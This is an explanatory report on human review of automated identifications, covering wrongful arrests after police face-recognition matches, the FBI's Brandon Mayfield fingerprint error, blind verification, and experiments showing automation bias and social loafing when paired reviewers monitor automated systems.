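A second analyst would not have solved the problem the inspectors describe, because it arises after the analysts have finished, when officers mistake a lead for proof. Those officers might even find a match more convincing if two specialists had signed it.

### Four wrongful arrests

In 2024 police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud. His lawsuit alleges that Detective Ryan Kilmer relied solely on a face-recognition match and did not properly verify his identity, although the department's policy treats a match only as a lead. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. The detective could have looked into this before the arrest.

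On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the lawsuit. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also found that Kilmer does not, at this stage, have qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

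Police also needed a warrant to arrest Osorio, so someone outside the department had to review the case. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that police would not have gotten the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. An outside reviewer has little reason to share a detective's bias, but cannot find a weakness in evidence if the detective does not disclose where it came from.

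The NYPD arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after using face recognition to investigate a public lewdness incident in Manhattan. Williams told CBS New York that he is 6 feet 2 inches tall and the wanted man was 5 feet 6. He spent two days in custody. The case ended in July after phone data indicated that he had been elsewhere, according to Particle News' *City watchdog urged to probe NYPD facial recognition after wrongful arrest*. His lawyer, Diane Akerman of Legal Aid, says that prosecutors continued the case even after the defence told them it had evidence that he was elsewhere.

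If the unit followed the procedure in the current policy, an analyst, a colleague and a supervisor all approved the match. None of them could have measured Williams's height from a photograph of his face. The detective, who could compare the suspect's description with Williams in person, had a much better chance of noticing the eight-inch difference.

Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, accused a man named Dillon of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in 2023. Dillon told them that he had been more than 300 miles away. Their key evidence against this alibi was the face recognition match itself, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. They should have used the alibi to test the match. Dillon was later cleared, and in June 2026 he joined a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union. CBS counts more than a dozen wrongful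 arrests in recent years linked to face recognition.

In a fourth case, police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating bank fraud when face recognition led them to a woman in Tennessee. The local broadcaster WDAY reported that a detective compared the suspect with the woman's driving-licence and social-media photographs and judged that their features, build and hair were alike. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before she was transferred to North Dakota. Her bank records later showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. The detective had checked the match only by looking for the same resemblance that the software had found. The city now faces a lawsuit over the arrest.

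### How well people compare faces

Comparing two photographs of strangers is surprisingly hard, even though people easily recognise a friend in a bad photograph. David White and colleagues tested this skill in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), using candidate lists from a system that screens Australian passport applications for fraud. Participants had to decide whether any candidate was the person in the application photograph. Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces and more than 60% of the children's. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better, but specially trained examiners did better by 20 percentage points.

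Practice alone may not help because passport officers rarely learn which of their decisions were wrong. The result also gives a police force reason to choose a trained examiner as the second reviewer, since the examiner's judgement would be noticeably better than that of another error-prone passport officer.

Knowing an earlier verdict also influences reviewers. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020), John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some saw a label with an earlier decision, "same" or "different", supposedly from a computer or a person, and others saw no label. The labels shifted the ratings by a full step on the response scale. Volunteers told matching from non-matching pairs just as well with labels as without, but the labels changed how much resemblance they required to call a pair a match.

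In a simple model of this effect, each reviewer's impression of similarity follows a bell curve, with a higher average for true matches than for false ones. As in the earlier example, each confirms 10% of false alerts and 95% of true ones without a label. If a "same" label lowers the resemblance they require by half a standard deviation, each confirms about 22% of false alerts and 98% of true ones. If both must confirm an alert, they then let through 47 of 1,000 false alerts instead of 10. They also keep about 87 of the 90 true matches instead of 81, but a force that added the second reviewer to prevent wrongful arrests would lose much of that protection.

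The volunteers trusted people less than computers at identifying faces, yet a label from a person influenced them as much as one from a computer. A police analyst who knows that a colleague has already confirmed the match may therefore be influenced as much as one who knows only that the software found it. Blind verification, which fingerprint laboratories also use, removes the colleague's influence but not necessarily the software's.

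Later experiments tested whether people can correct the algorithm's errors. Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock ran five experiments for *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (2023), in which participants saw the decisions of a simulated system that was more than 90% accurate. Participants were more accurate with the system's decisions than without them, but they were consistently less accurate than the system alone, because they overruled many of its correct decisions and failed to correct many of its errors. This happened even when the system's errors were on pairs of faces that people usually judged correctly without help, which should be the easiest errors for a human reviewer to catch.

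The best evidence for adding reviewers comes from *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (2018), by P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues. They gave 20 difficult pairs of photographs to 184 people, including 57 forensic face examiners and 31 students, and to four algorithms. Each person rated every pair on a seven-point scale from "different people" to "same person". They measured accuracy as the chance that a random matching pair gets a higher rating than a random non-matching pair, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

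The median score was 0.93 for face examiners and 0.68 for students, and the best algorithm scored 0.96. Averaging the ratings of four examiners raised the median to 1. Combining one examiner with the best algorithm also gave a median of 1, better than combining two examiners. The gain was large, but the test had only 20 pairs, so a perfect score does not mean that such a team would never make a mistake.

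Police procedures differ from this experiment in ways that probably make the gain smaller. The examiners rated the pairs without seeing one another's ratings or the algorithm's, and the researchers combined the ratings afterwards. In a police search, the algorithm selects the candidates first, and the analyst judges them knowing this. A force could get closer to the experimental result by having two examiners rate the whole candidate list separately and combining their ratings afterwards.

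### A second look or different evidence

Two careful examiners who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake, because they compare the same photographs. If the probe image is blurred, it is blurred for both of them, and if an innocent candidate looks like the culprit, both will see the resemblance. An error in the face comparison makes an error in a check of phone location records hardly any more likely, because an innocent man's resemblance to a thief has almost nothing to do with where his phone was at the time of the theft.

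With the earlier figures, if the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, only about 60% of the people both confirm are the right ones. Suppose the force instead checks the first reviewer's confirmations against location records, which place the right person near the scene 80% of the time and an innocent person there 1% of the time. That leaves about 68 true alerts and one false one, so almost 99% are right. The location check loses more true matches than a second reviewer would, because some phones are off or at home, but investigators can still pursue those people in other ways.

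Other evidence, however, is not always independent of the face match. After software picks a man because he resembles the suspect, a detective may put his photograph in a line-up, and the witness is quite likely to choose him because he resembles the person she saw. Her identification rests largely on the resemblance the software already found, so it corroborates the match less than it appears to. CaraComp describes this sequence as a common route from a wrong match to a warrant.

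Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a face recognition match from grainy footage of a shop theft. The person who picked him from a line-up worked for the shop's security contractor and had seen the theft only on the footage. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a match followed by a line-up.

A criminal record can mislead in a similar way. A search of the New York department's own collection can only return people with an earlier arrest or parole record, so finding an earlier arrest in a candidate's background check does little to support the match. A record of similar crimes nearby would be more informative, though still far from proof.

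Live face recognition gives officers another source of evidence, because they can speak to the person. Police in Western Australia ran live cameras at 43 locations from 22 June to 31 October 2026, and a person reviewed each alert. According to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026), the cameras scanned about 1.38 million faces, and police made 122 arrests and counted nine incorrect alerts. Officers spoke to all nine people and arrested none of them. The review on screen had therefore failed to stop these nine errors, and officers discovered them only after approaching the person. (The count may leave out alerts that reviewers rejected at once.)

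The police calculated an error rate of 0.00065% by dividing nine false alerts by the number of faces scanned. Civil Liberties Australia disputes this method. The share of alerts that are wrong matters more to a passer-by whom an officer stops. If each arrest followed one correct alert, there were at least 131 alerts, and no more than about 7% of them were wrong. That is a good result, but it may not hold elsewhere. University of Essex researchers studied different police deployments and found that 14 of 22 matches that led to stops were wrong.

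### Speed and the case for a ban

The police case against extra review is strongest in emergencies, when an hour's wait for a second analyst could do real harm. The UK government's factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), notes that searches of recorded images can help identify missing people as well as suspects. The NYPD's policy allows searches to stop an imminent threat, such as a terrorist attack, and to identify someone who is unconscious or has lost their memory.

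How much a check delays police depends on its type. A trained colleague can compare two photographs in minutes, so a second look adds little time to an investigation that takes days. Getting phone or bank records can take much longer and may require a court order, but these slower checks are often more useful. To lose less time, police can warn a possible victim, visit the suspect or ask where he was, then wait for the records before they detain him. Doctors can often use a tentative name to look for an unconscious patient's relatives and correct it later if it is wrong.

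Some critics think no amount of review would make police use acceptable. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calls for a ban in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (2025). He cites a Washington Post investigation that found officers routinely ignore the rules and arrest the software's most likely match without investigating first. The findings in New York and in England and Wales give this argument some support, since staff there did not always follow existing safeguards. But the findings don't show how often these lapses lead to wrongful arrests. Legal Aid says it has seen seven wrongful arrests in New York in the past five years, but people can become suspects without learning that face recognition was the reason. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch says British police are not logging their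 use of the technology.

The foundation, though, considers face recognition too dangerous in police hands even if it is fully accurate. Reviewers can reduce arrests of innocent people, but they cannot resolve an objection to the power to identify people in this way. The British government has chosen regulation over a ban. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published a week before the inspectors' report, announced new laws and an independent watchdog for police use.

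## Fingerprint identification and the Mayfield error

Fingerprint laboratories work much like police face-recognition units. A computer searches a database for the most similar prints, and an examiner decides whether any of them matches. At the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), a second examiner must verify every match. In 2004 this procedure linked Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, to the train bombings in Madrid. Three FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert all wrongly identified a fingerprint from the investigation as his. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, sets out what each of the four knew when he examined the print.

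### Four examiners, one mistake

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van and asked other countries, through Interpol, to help identify the fingerprints on it. Terry Green, an FBI examiner, marked features of one print, and a computer search of the FBI's criminal file returned the 20 most similar prints. Mayfield's print, which was on file because of a teenage arrest that led to no conviction, ranked fourth.

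Green concluded that Mayfield's left index finger had made the print, and stopped going through the list. He did not yet know Mayfield's name. Before he finished, he had shown the two prints to Michael Wieners, a unit chief, who said the comparison looked good. Nearly everyone who examined the prints afterward knew that the FBI had found a match.

| Who looked | What they knew | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
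| Terry Green, FBI | The computer's list of candidates, without names | Match |
| John Massey, a retired FBI examiner on contract | Green had found a match | Match |
| Michael Wieners, FBI unit chief | Green and Massey had found a match | Match, without a full examination of his own |
| Two other FBI examiners, informally | At least one knew of Green's match | Similarities and differences; neither had time to finish |
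| Spanish police laboratory | The FBI had found a match | No match |
| Kenneth Moses, court-appointed expert | The FBI had found a match | Match |

The upper left of the print contained clear details that Mayfield's prints lacked, and Wieners said that this area gave him "heartburn from the get-go". Under FBI rules, a single difference ruled out a match unless the examiner had a valid explanation for it. Green attributed the difference to a separate touch, and Wieners accepted this. One of the two informal reviewers did not think it was a separate touch, and may have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing. Nobody had asked him for a formal verdict, so his doubts did not affect the outcome.

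### The Spanish objection

On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative. Two days later, without having asked for their reasons, the FBI Laboratory told the bureau's counterterrorism staff that it was "absolutely confident" in the match. Other officials pressed for a meeting, and Wieners flew to Madrid to explain the FBI's position. The Spanish examiners had found eight similarities, but also differences they could not explain, including some in the upper left of the print. Wieners left expecting them to come to agree with the FBI. Two Spanish officials later said that their side had agreed only to re-examine the print.

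Meanwhile the FBI's investigators had found nothing that connected Mayfield to the bombings. They had no record of him travelling abroad, and his passport had expired. They could have used this evidence to test the match, as police could have done in the wrongful arrests that followed face matches. Instead they tried to reconcile it with the match, suggesting that he might have travelled under an alias, or touched the bag in the United States before someone else took it to Spain.

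By then the examiners also knew that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. Wieners admitted that they might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* gives a reason to keep such information from examiners. Examiners usually get it from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted, so they are badly placed to judge how strong the rest of a case is.

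When reporters began asking about an American suspect, the FBI feared that Mayfield would flee. It arrested him on 6 May as a material witness, a person a court may detain to secure their testimony. The sworn statement supporting the warrant called the match a "100% identification". The judge later agreed to an outside review. Mayfield's lawyers chose Moses from three experts the FBI Laboratory had recommended, and on 19 May Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's.

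That same day the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. They had found documents in his name after several suspects blew themselves up during a police raid, and they had his fingerprints on file from an immigration offence. His middle finger matched the whole print, including the upper left, and his thumb matched another print on the bag.

The error came to light because the police found a better candidate, Daoud, not because someone rechecked the match to Mayfield. Even then, two FBI examiners suggested that Mayfield had made the lower part of the print and Daoud the upper part. The court released Mayfield on 20 May, two weeks after his arrest, and the FBI withdrew its identification four days later.

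### Why the examiners agreed

The FBI's database held the prints of more than 47 million people, or about 470 million fingers, but not Daoud's. As with faces, the search still returned the closest lookalikes. Suppose any given finger has one chance in 100 million of resembling a crime-scene print closely enough to fool an examiner. If detectives found a suspect by other means, there would be about one chance in ten million that one of his ten fingers was such a lookalike. A search of 470 million fingers would find nearly five lookalikes on average, and the computer would put them near the top of its list.

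Ken Smith, a fingerprint examiner, told the Inspector General that he had come across 25 to 30 mistaken identifications in 14 years on a certification board. All but one involved a candidate from a computer search.

Mayfield's fingerprint was unusually similar to Daoud's. According to *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*, a chapter of the 2006 report, other FBI examiners later identified Daoud using ten of the same features that Green had used to identify Mayfield. Moses said that he had never seen or read of two people's prints sharing even eight. Green had charted 15 matching features in all, but the other five did not exist on Daoud's finger. After finding ten real similarities, he had read five more into blurred parts of the crime-scene print because he saw them in Mayfield's print. The Inspector General calls this circular reasoning, and a verifier who compares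 the same two prints side by side can easily make the same mistake.

The influence of the earlier verdicts is less clear. Several members of an expert panel convened by the FBI thought that knowing Green's conclusion had "tainted" the later reviews. The Inspector General found too little evidence to conclude that it had tainted Massey's, since Massey refused an interview and had left no notes. His colleagues described him as independent-minded. But Wieners admitted that his regard for Green and Massey had biased him.

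The Inspector General also pointed out that Moses made the same error without any pressure to agree with FBI colleagues. That argument is weaker than it looks because Moses knew the FBI's conclusion, so it is unclear from his agreement whether that knowledge or the resemblance between the prints misled him. Hiding the first verdict would have helped if the knowledge misled him, but a blind reviewer might well have made the same mistake if the resemblance was the cause.

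### Open and blind verification

Examiners call their normal procedure ACE-V, after its four steps. In analysis, the examiner studies the crime-scene print by itself and decides whether it is clear enough to use. In comparison, she puts it next to a known print and looks for agreement, from the overall pattern down to the points where single ridges end or split. In evaluation, she decides whether the two prints came from the same source, came from different sources, or whether the result is inconclusive. In verification, a second examiner repeats the first three steps.

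In open verification, unlike blind verification, the second examiner knows what the first one concluded. All verification at the FBI was open in 2004, and because the laboratory verified only identifications, a request for verification was enough to reveal the first examiner's conclusion. Examiners could pick their own verifiers. If a verifier declined to confirm a match, a supervisor could ask another one without recording the refusal. A match could therefore count as verified even after an examiner had declined to confirm it.

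*A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, reports that the FBI had changed much of this. Supervisors now chose the verifiers. Examiners had to record their analysis of a crime-scene print before they saw any known print, which makes circular reasoning harder. The laboratory also introduced blind verification, mainly for cases that depend on one print, as Mayfield's did.

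The blind verification procedure limits several of the ways a reviewer could guess the first examiner's conclusion. The blind verifier comes from a different team, where she is less likely to have overheard anything about the case. She receives photographs instead of the computer's search screen, so she does not learn that the software proposed the match. Some of her cases are prints that the first examiner excluded or could not decide on, so she cannot assume there is a match to confirm. Examiners told the Inspector General that they could not guess the earlier conclusion.

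When examiners disagree, they review each other's work and try to resolve the disagreement, and their superiors intervene if they cannot. The Inspector General had worried that one examiner might persuade the other to change their mind, and had suggested giving the prints to a new examiner. The FBI kept its procedure but added blind verification of any identification that results from a dispute.

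The psychologist Itiel Dror has shown that outside information can change an expert's judgement of the same two prints. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested five experienced examiners. They gave each examiner a pair of prints that he or she had judged to be a match in casework years earlier, and falsely said it was the pair from the Mayfield case. Only one examiner still called it a match. Three decided that the prints came from different people, and one could not decide. The sample was very small and the hint was unusually strong. The hint also pushed examiners away from a match, whereas open verification pushes them towards one.

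### How often examiners are wrong

*Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* recounts that some examiners used to claim their method had a "zero error rate". In *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions*, Bradford Ulery and colleagues (2011) tested 169 examiners on about 100 pairs of prints each, and knew the right answer for every pair. The examiners wrongly judged 0.1% of the non-matching pairs to be matches and wrongly excluded 7.5% of the matching pairs.

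Even a false positive rate of 0.1% matters in database searches, because most candidates are wrong. If only 50 of 1,000 candidates were true matches, roughly one in 50 identifications would be false at the study's rates.

No two examiners in the study made the same false identification, which suggests that a blind verifier would have caught all six. But six errors are too few to rule out an occasional pair of prints, like Mayfield's and Daoud's, that several examiners would wrongly match.

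The study offers better evidence about false negatives because it produced far more of them. The team later retested 72 of the examiners and estimated in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* that an independent second examiner would contradict 81% of false negatives and repeat the other 19%. If errors were fully independent, the second examiner would repeat only 8% or 9%, so the correlation is low, at about 0.1. This is partly because a few examiners made a disproportionate share of these errors, so a randomly chosen colleague was likely to do better. Yet the FBI does not require a second examiner to verify most exclusions, so many cases never get the check that would catch most false negatives.

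The retest also casts doubt on the FBI's old verification. Examiners repeated only 89% of their own identifications, and most of those who changed their minds switched to "inconclusive". Yet Wieners told the Inspector General that he had not had to resolve any dispute between an examiner and a verifier since he became unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. The test prints may have been harder than everyday ones, and examiners may have settled some disputes among themselves. Still, if verifiers had judged the prints independently, at least a few disputes would probably have reached him.

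Error rates also vary with the material. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* describes a similar test in which 226 examiners compared palm prints, with a false positive rate of 0.7% and a false negative rate of 9.5%. Participants in such studies may leave some items unanswered, a problem that *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* addresses. If they skip the pairs they find hardest, the published rates will be too low. Participants also know they are being tested and may be more careful than usual.

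### Test cases in routine work

A laboratory can avoid that last problem by mixing test cases into its ordinary work. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which is independent of the police, began doing this in 2015. Its staff studied how real evidence reached each section, then made up cases that would arrive in the same way. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) announced that it was extending the programme to fingerprints and that analysts would not know whether a case was real.

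*Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) covers about two and a half years of these tests, in which the laboratory inserted 376 prints in 144 cases. Examiners made no false identifications, but they did make other kinds of error. When the true source was in the database, the computer listed that person as a candidate only about 42% of the time, and a second examiner reviewing the same lists could not have found the rest.

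The absence of false identifications is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that they are rare. If an error does not occur in n independent trials, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. Even if all 376 prints had given examiners a chance to make a false identification, the true rate could be as high as about 0.8%, eight times the rate in the 2011 study. A laboratory needs thousands of test prints to measure a rate as low as that study's.

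Test cases only measure how often examiners and verifiers make mistakes, while blind verification may stop a mistake in a real case. They also take up laboratory time, because someone has to produce convincing evidence and paperwork and the examiners then have to work through it. A big-city laboratory can probably manage one test case a week. In a laboratory with two examiners, the same work would take up a larger share of their time, and they might spot the fakes more easily.

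### Which cases to check blind

The usual objection to blind verification of every case is that no laboratory could afford it. After the Mayfield error, an FBI review team proposed mixing decoy prints into verification packages and suggested that up to 10% of the packages contain no match. The Inspector General wanted some decoys among all verifications. Wieners and several examiners tried to make suitable decoys but found the work difficult and slow. A consultant to the Inspector General had foreseen part of the problem, which is that a decoy must be a close lookalike to be useful, and close lookalikes are rare.

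Most of the expense of blind verification comes from hiding the first examiner's verdict. The FBI already pays a second examiner to verify each identification, and comparing two prints takes her no longer when she does not know that verdict. But someone has to prepare unmarked photographs, and the laboratory has to send her enough non-matches that she cannot assume the first examiner found a match.

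The FBI therefore uses blind verification selectively, so the choice of cases matters. Soon after the error, it had examiners who did not know the original results recheck 16 earlier identifications made from digital images. They confirmed all 16. But the Inspector General found that image quality had not caused the Mayfield error, so the FBI had picked the wrong cases to recheck. The Inspector General suggested rechecking cases in which a database search had linked a suspect to a crime by a single print.

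Laboratories could also let examiners ask for a blind check when they feel unsure, but Green was certain about Mayfield and would not have asked for one. The FBI's rule applies to single-print cases however confident the examiner is. It leaves most cases with several matching prints to open verification, on the reasoning that an innocent person might have one fingerprint that closely resembles the culprit's but is much less likely to have two.

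## Experiments on pairs who watch an automated system

Psychologists can measure what a second person adds by giving some people a task alone and others the same task in pairs, whereas nobody can rerun the Mayfield case with a single examiner. In most of these experiments, an automated system does much of the work, and the participants are supposed to notice its errors. The pairs have usually done little better than one person, partly because people check less when a partner shares the responsibility.

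### A second crew member in a simulated cockpit

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes experiments in which students flew a simplified aircraft on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. An automated aid announced most events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and told them which button to press. The students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map never did.

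In the first experiment, 80 students worked alone, half of them with the aid, which failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Over all 100 events, however, the aid raised the number of correct responses from about 84 to 89.

Skitka then compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The aid again failed to announce six events, which gave each crew six chances to make an error of omission. It also gave six wrong instructions, and obeying one was an error of commission. Across the whole experiment, participants made on average 1.85 of the six possible omission errors and 3.25 of the six possible commission errors. Adding a second crew member did not significantly change either number.

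Independent reviewers would have done much better. If one person misses 31% of the unannounced events (1.85 of six), two people who watch independently should both miss only about 10%, or 0.6 of six. By the same reasoning, a pair should obey about 1.8 of the wrong instructions instead of 3.25. These figures are rough because Skitka's averages combine people who worked alone with pairs. Still, an experiment of this size would very probably have detected differences that large, though it could easily have missed a smaller benefit, such as half an error per session.

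The design also limited what the second person could do. Only the "pilot" could press the buttons, so a "co-pilot" who noticed a problem had to speak up in time. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, to simulate the other duties of a real crew. A parallel NASA study found that automation bias persisted in crews of two professional pilots, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

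Skitka told some participants that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must, and half of all crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction. Neither the order to verify nor the prompt significantly reduced errors. Another group learned about the two types of error and how to avoid them. Its members averaged 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 in the group told only that they could verify. This somewhat supports the EU AI Act's provision on making overseers aware of automation bias. But the trained participants still obeyed more than two in five of the wrong instructions, and the training did not reduce omissions at all.

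### A shared task in a simulated chemical plant

Skitka did not record how often each person looked at the gauges, so her results cannot show whether both crew members watched carefully and made the same mistakes or each left the watching to the other. Cymek and colleagues measured the checking directly.

The 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated control room for 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, which required mental arithmetic, and changed the coolant in two vessels. They also supervised an automated controller. In each of 144 events, the controller displayed a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it was about to take. To check the diagnosis fully, a participant had to open two raw readings. If she did nothing for five seconds, the event disappeared.

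The experiment led some participants to think they alone were responsible for the controller. The others met a partner and were told that both would supervise it, that a check by either would count for both, and that only the team's result mattered. A movable wall separated the partners, and they could not talk.

People working alone fully checked 112.3 of the 144 events on average. People who believed they shared the task checked 84.6, about 25% fewer. Pairs checked 125 events between them, counting every event that at least one partner had checked.

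These averages allow a rough estimate of how much coverage the pairs lost to loafing. A person working alone checked 78% of events. Two such people choosing events independently would together have checked 1 − 0.22², or 95%, which is 137 events. Each partner checked only 59%, and two independent people at that rate would cover about 119. The real pairs covered slightly more than that, so there is no sign that partners tended to skip the same events. Coverage fell because each person checked less, which eliminated about half of what the second person could have added.

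The difference between pairs (125 checks) and lone participants (112.3) was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Cymek and colleagues concluded that redundancy had not improved reliability, but the data do not establish that, because a non-significant result does not show that the true difference is zero. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published test runs from about 6 fewer checks for pairs to about 31 more. That range includes a slight loss and almost the largest possible gain, which was about 32 checks because lone participants already checked 112 of 144.

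The true uncertainty is probably greater still, because the published test seems to count each pair's score twice. Half of the participants were in the shared condition, which makes only about nine pairs, but the test has the degrees of freedom of 36 separate people.

Over the session, lone participants checked slightly more as they gained practice, while those with a partner checked slightly less. Pairs had a clear advantage in the first eight minutes but almost none for most of the remaining time. The decline among pairs is worrying because reviewers do their job for months, though nobody knows whether it would continue that long. The controller made no mistakes during the session, so the experiment shows how often people checked but not how many errors they would have caught.

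### How much loafing cancels the benefit

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the political scientist Scott Sagan asked whether more guards would make American nuclear plants safer. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that they could make the plants less safe. A larger force is more likely to include a traitor who can disable all of it, guards may shirk when they know that others are on duty, and managers who feel safer may take more risks.

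Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, sets out the numbers behind Sagan's model of shirking. A lone guard is 75% effective. Every guard who joins lowers the effectiveness of each member by 15 percentage points, so two guards are each 60% effective, three are each 45% effective, and six are useless. If any one guard is enough to stop an attack, and each succeeds or fails independently with probability q, a force of n guards stops it with probability

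1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The same formula applies to reviewers when a single objection can stop a wrong decision. Bunn shows how much the result depends on the assumed rate of shirking by replacing the 15-point loss with a proportional one, in which each new member reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level. The table gives the probability that the whole group succeeds.

| People | Each loses 15 points per added person | Each loses 15% per added person | Each loses 5% per added person | No loafing |
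|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 86.9% | 91.7% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 83.4% | 90.4% | 96.6% | 98.4% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 91.5% | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 55.6% | 91.7% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 0% | 91.2% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |

Under Sagan's assumption, two people do better than one, a third makes the result slightly worse, and five do worse than one. With a proportional loss of 15%, the group keeps improving up to five people, although the last two add hardly anything. With a loss of 5%, the group is still improving at six people, and cost is the only reason to stop there.

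Bunn finds a proportional loss more plausible, because many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently do not think that a sixth guard makes the others useless. He also points out that people can become more effective in groups, since guards who may run away when they expect attackers to overwhelm them might stand and fight if there were more of them. Nobody had data on the true curve, and Bunn proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear plants already stage.

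Later work was also divided. Yellman's *Redundancy in Designs* (2006) argued that critics of redundancy exaggerated its pitfalls. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated Sagan's three mechanisms and found that infiltration reduced security as the guard force grew. Shirking made extra guards inefficient and worsened the effect of infiltration. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it fits the table, where the proportional losses waste effort long before they do harm. For reviewers, the closest equivalent to an infiltrator is a shared source of error, such as a misleading photograph, which can fool any number of them.

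The experiments supply one point on the curve. In the chemical plant, adding one partner reduced each person's checking by about 25%, a slightly larger drop than the one from 75% to 60% in Sagan's model. How much that matters depends on how good a lone reviewer is. If a lone reviewer catches a share p of the errors, and each member of a pair catches a share q, the pair is better only when

q > 1 − √(1 − p).

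When p is 75%, the pair loses its advantage if each partner falls to 50%. When p is 90%, as it was for the reviewer in the million-face example who rejected nine in ten false alerts, the limit is 68%. A 25% drop would take her to 67.5%, and two such reviewers would together let through about 106 of 1,000 false alerts, compared with 100 for one careful reviewer. The pair's advantage therefore disappears after a smaller relative drop when the reviewers are good.

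### Telling people that their own work counts

People loaf mainly when they think their effort will not affect the outcome or that nobody will notice it. One possible remedy is to measure each person separately. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, tried this with 46 people in a similar simulated plant. Some worked alone, some believed they had a partner, and some believed they had a partner and were also told that the researchers would track each partner's monitoring and report it back to them. Those who believed they had a partner but expected no feedback checked least and were more likely to miss the automation's unexpected failures. Expecting feedback reduced the effect.

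Cymek's two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) used the same three conditions as that experiment but also compared whole pairs with people working alone. People who shared the task and expected feedback only on the team's result found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the two partners' combined results were no better than one person's. When partners expected individual feedback, each checked about as much as a person working alone, and the pairs outperformed single participants.

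This is the most useful result in the series, because it suggests that organisations can keep most of the benefit of a second reviewer without hiring anyone else. It also helps explain why pairs did poorly elsewhere. In the 2016 experiment, the instructions told partners that only the team's score mattered, which could encourage each of them to make less effort. Many workplaces do much the same when they record only that a case "passed two reviews".

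But the participants in these studies expected feedback soon after a single short session. A reviewer who hears every month that her work is fine may stop worrying about the next report. Feedback also requires cases with known answers, such as the test cases that the Houston laboratory slips into its normal queue.

### Checking after a colleague or a robot

In the chemical plant, partners worked at the same time and did not see each other's results. Reviewers of AI decisions more often work in sequence, where the second person knows what came before. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) summarises a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than someone who did the whole job alone. Checking less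 was reasonable, since most checks found nothing, but it meant that the second person was least attentive when the first finally made a mistake.

*Lean back or lean in?* then tests whether the same thing happens when a robot does the first check. Forty-two students searched pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and bad soldering. Each picture was blurred except for a small window that the student moved with the mouse, which let the software record how much of the board they looked at and for how long. Half the students worked alone. The others got boards on which a robot arm had supposedly already marked the defects. The marks were perfect on the first 240 boards, but on the last 80 the robot missed five of the 24 defects.

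People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of each picture, spent about the same time on it, and said they had tried hard. The people working after the robot apparently looked at the defects without noticing them. Other researchers have seen the same in pilots, who scanned a display showing that the aircraft was in the wrong flight mode but did not react.

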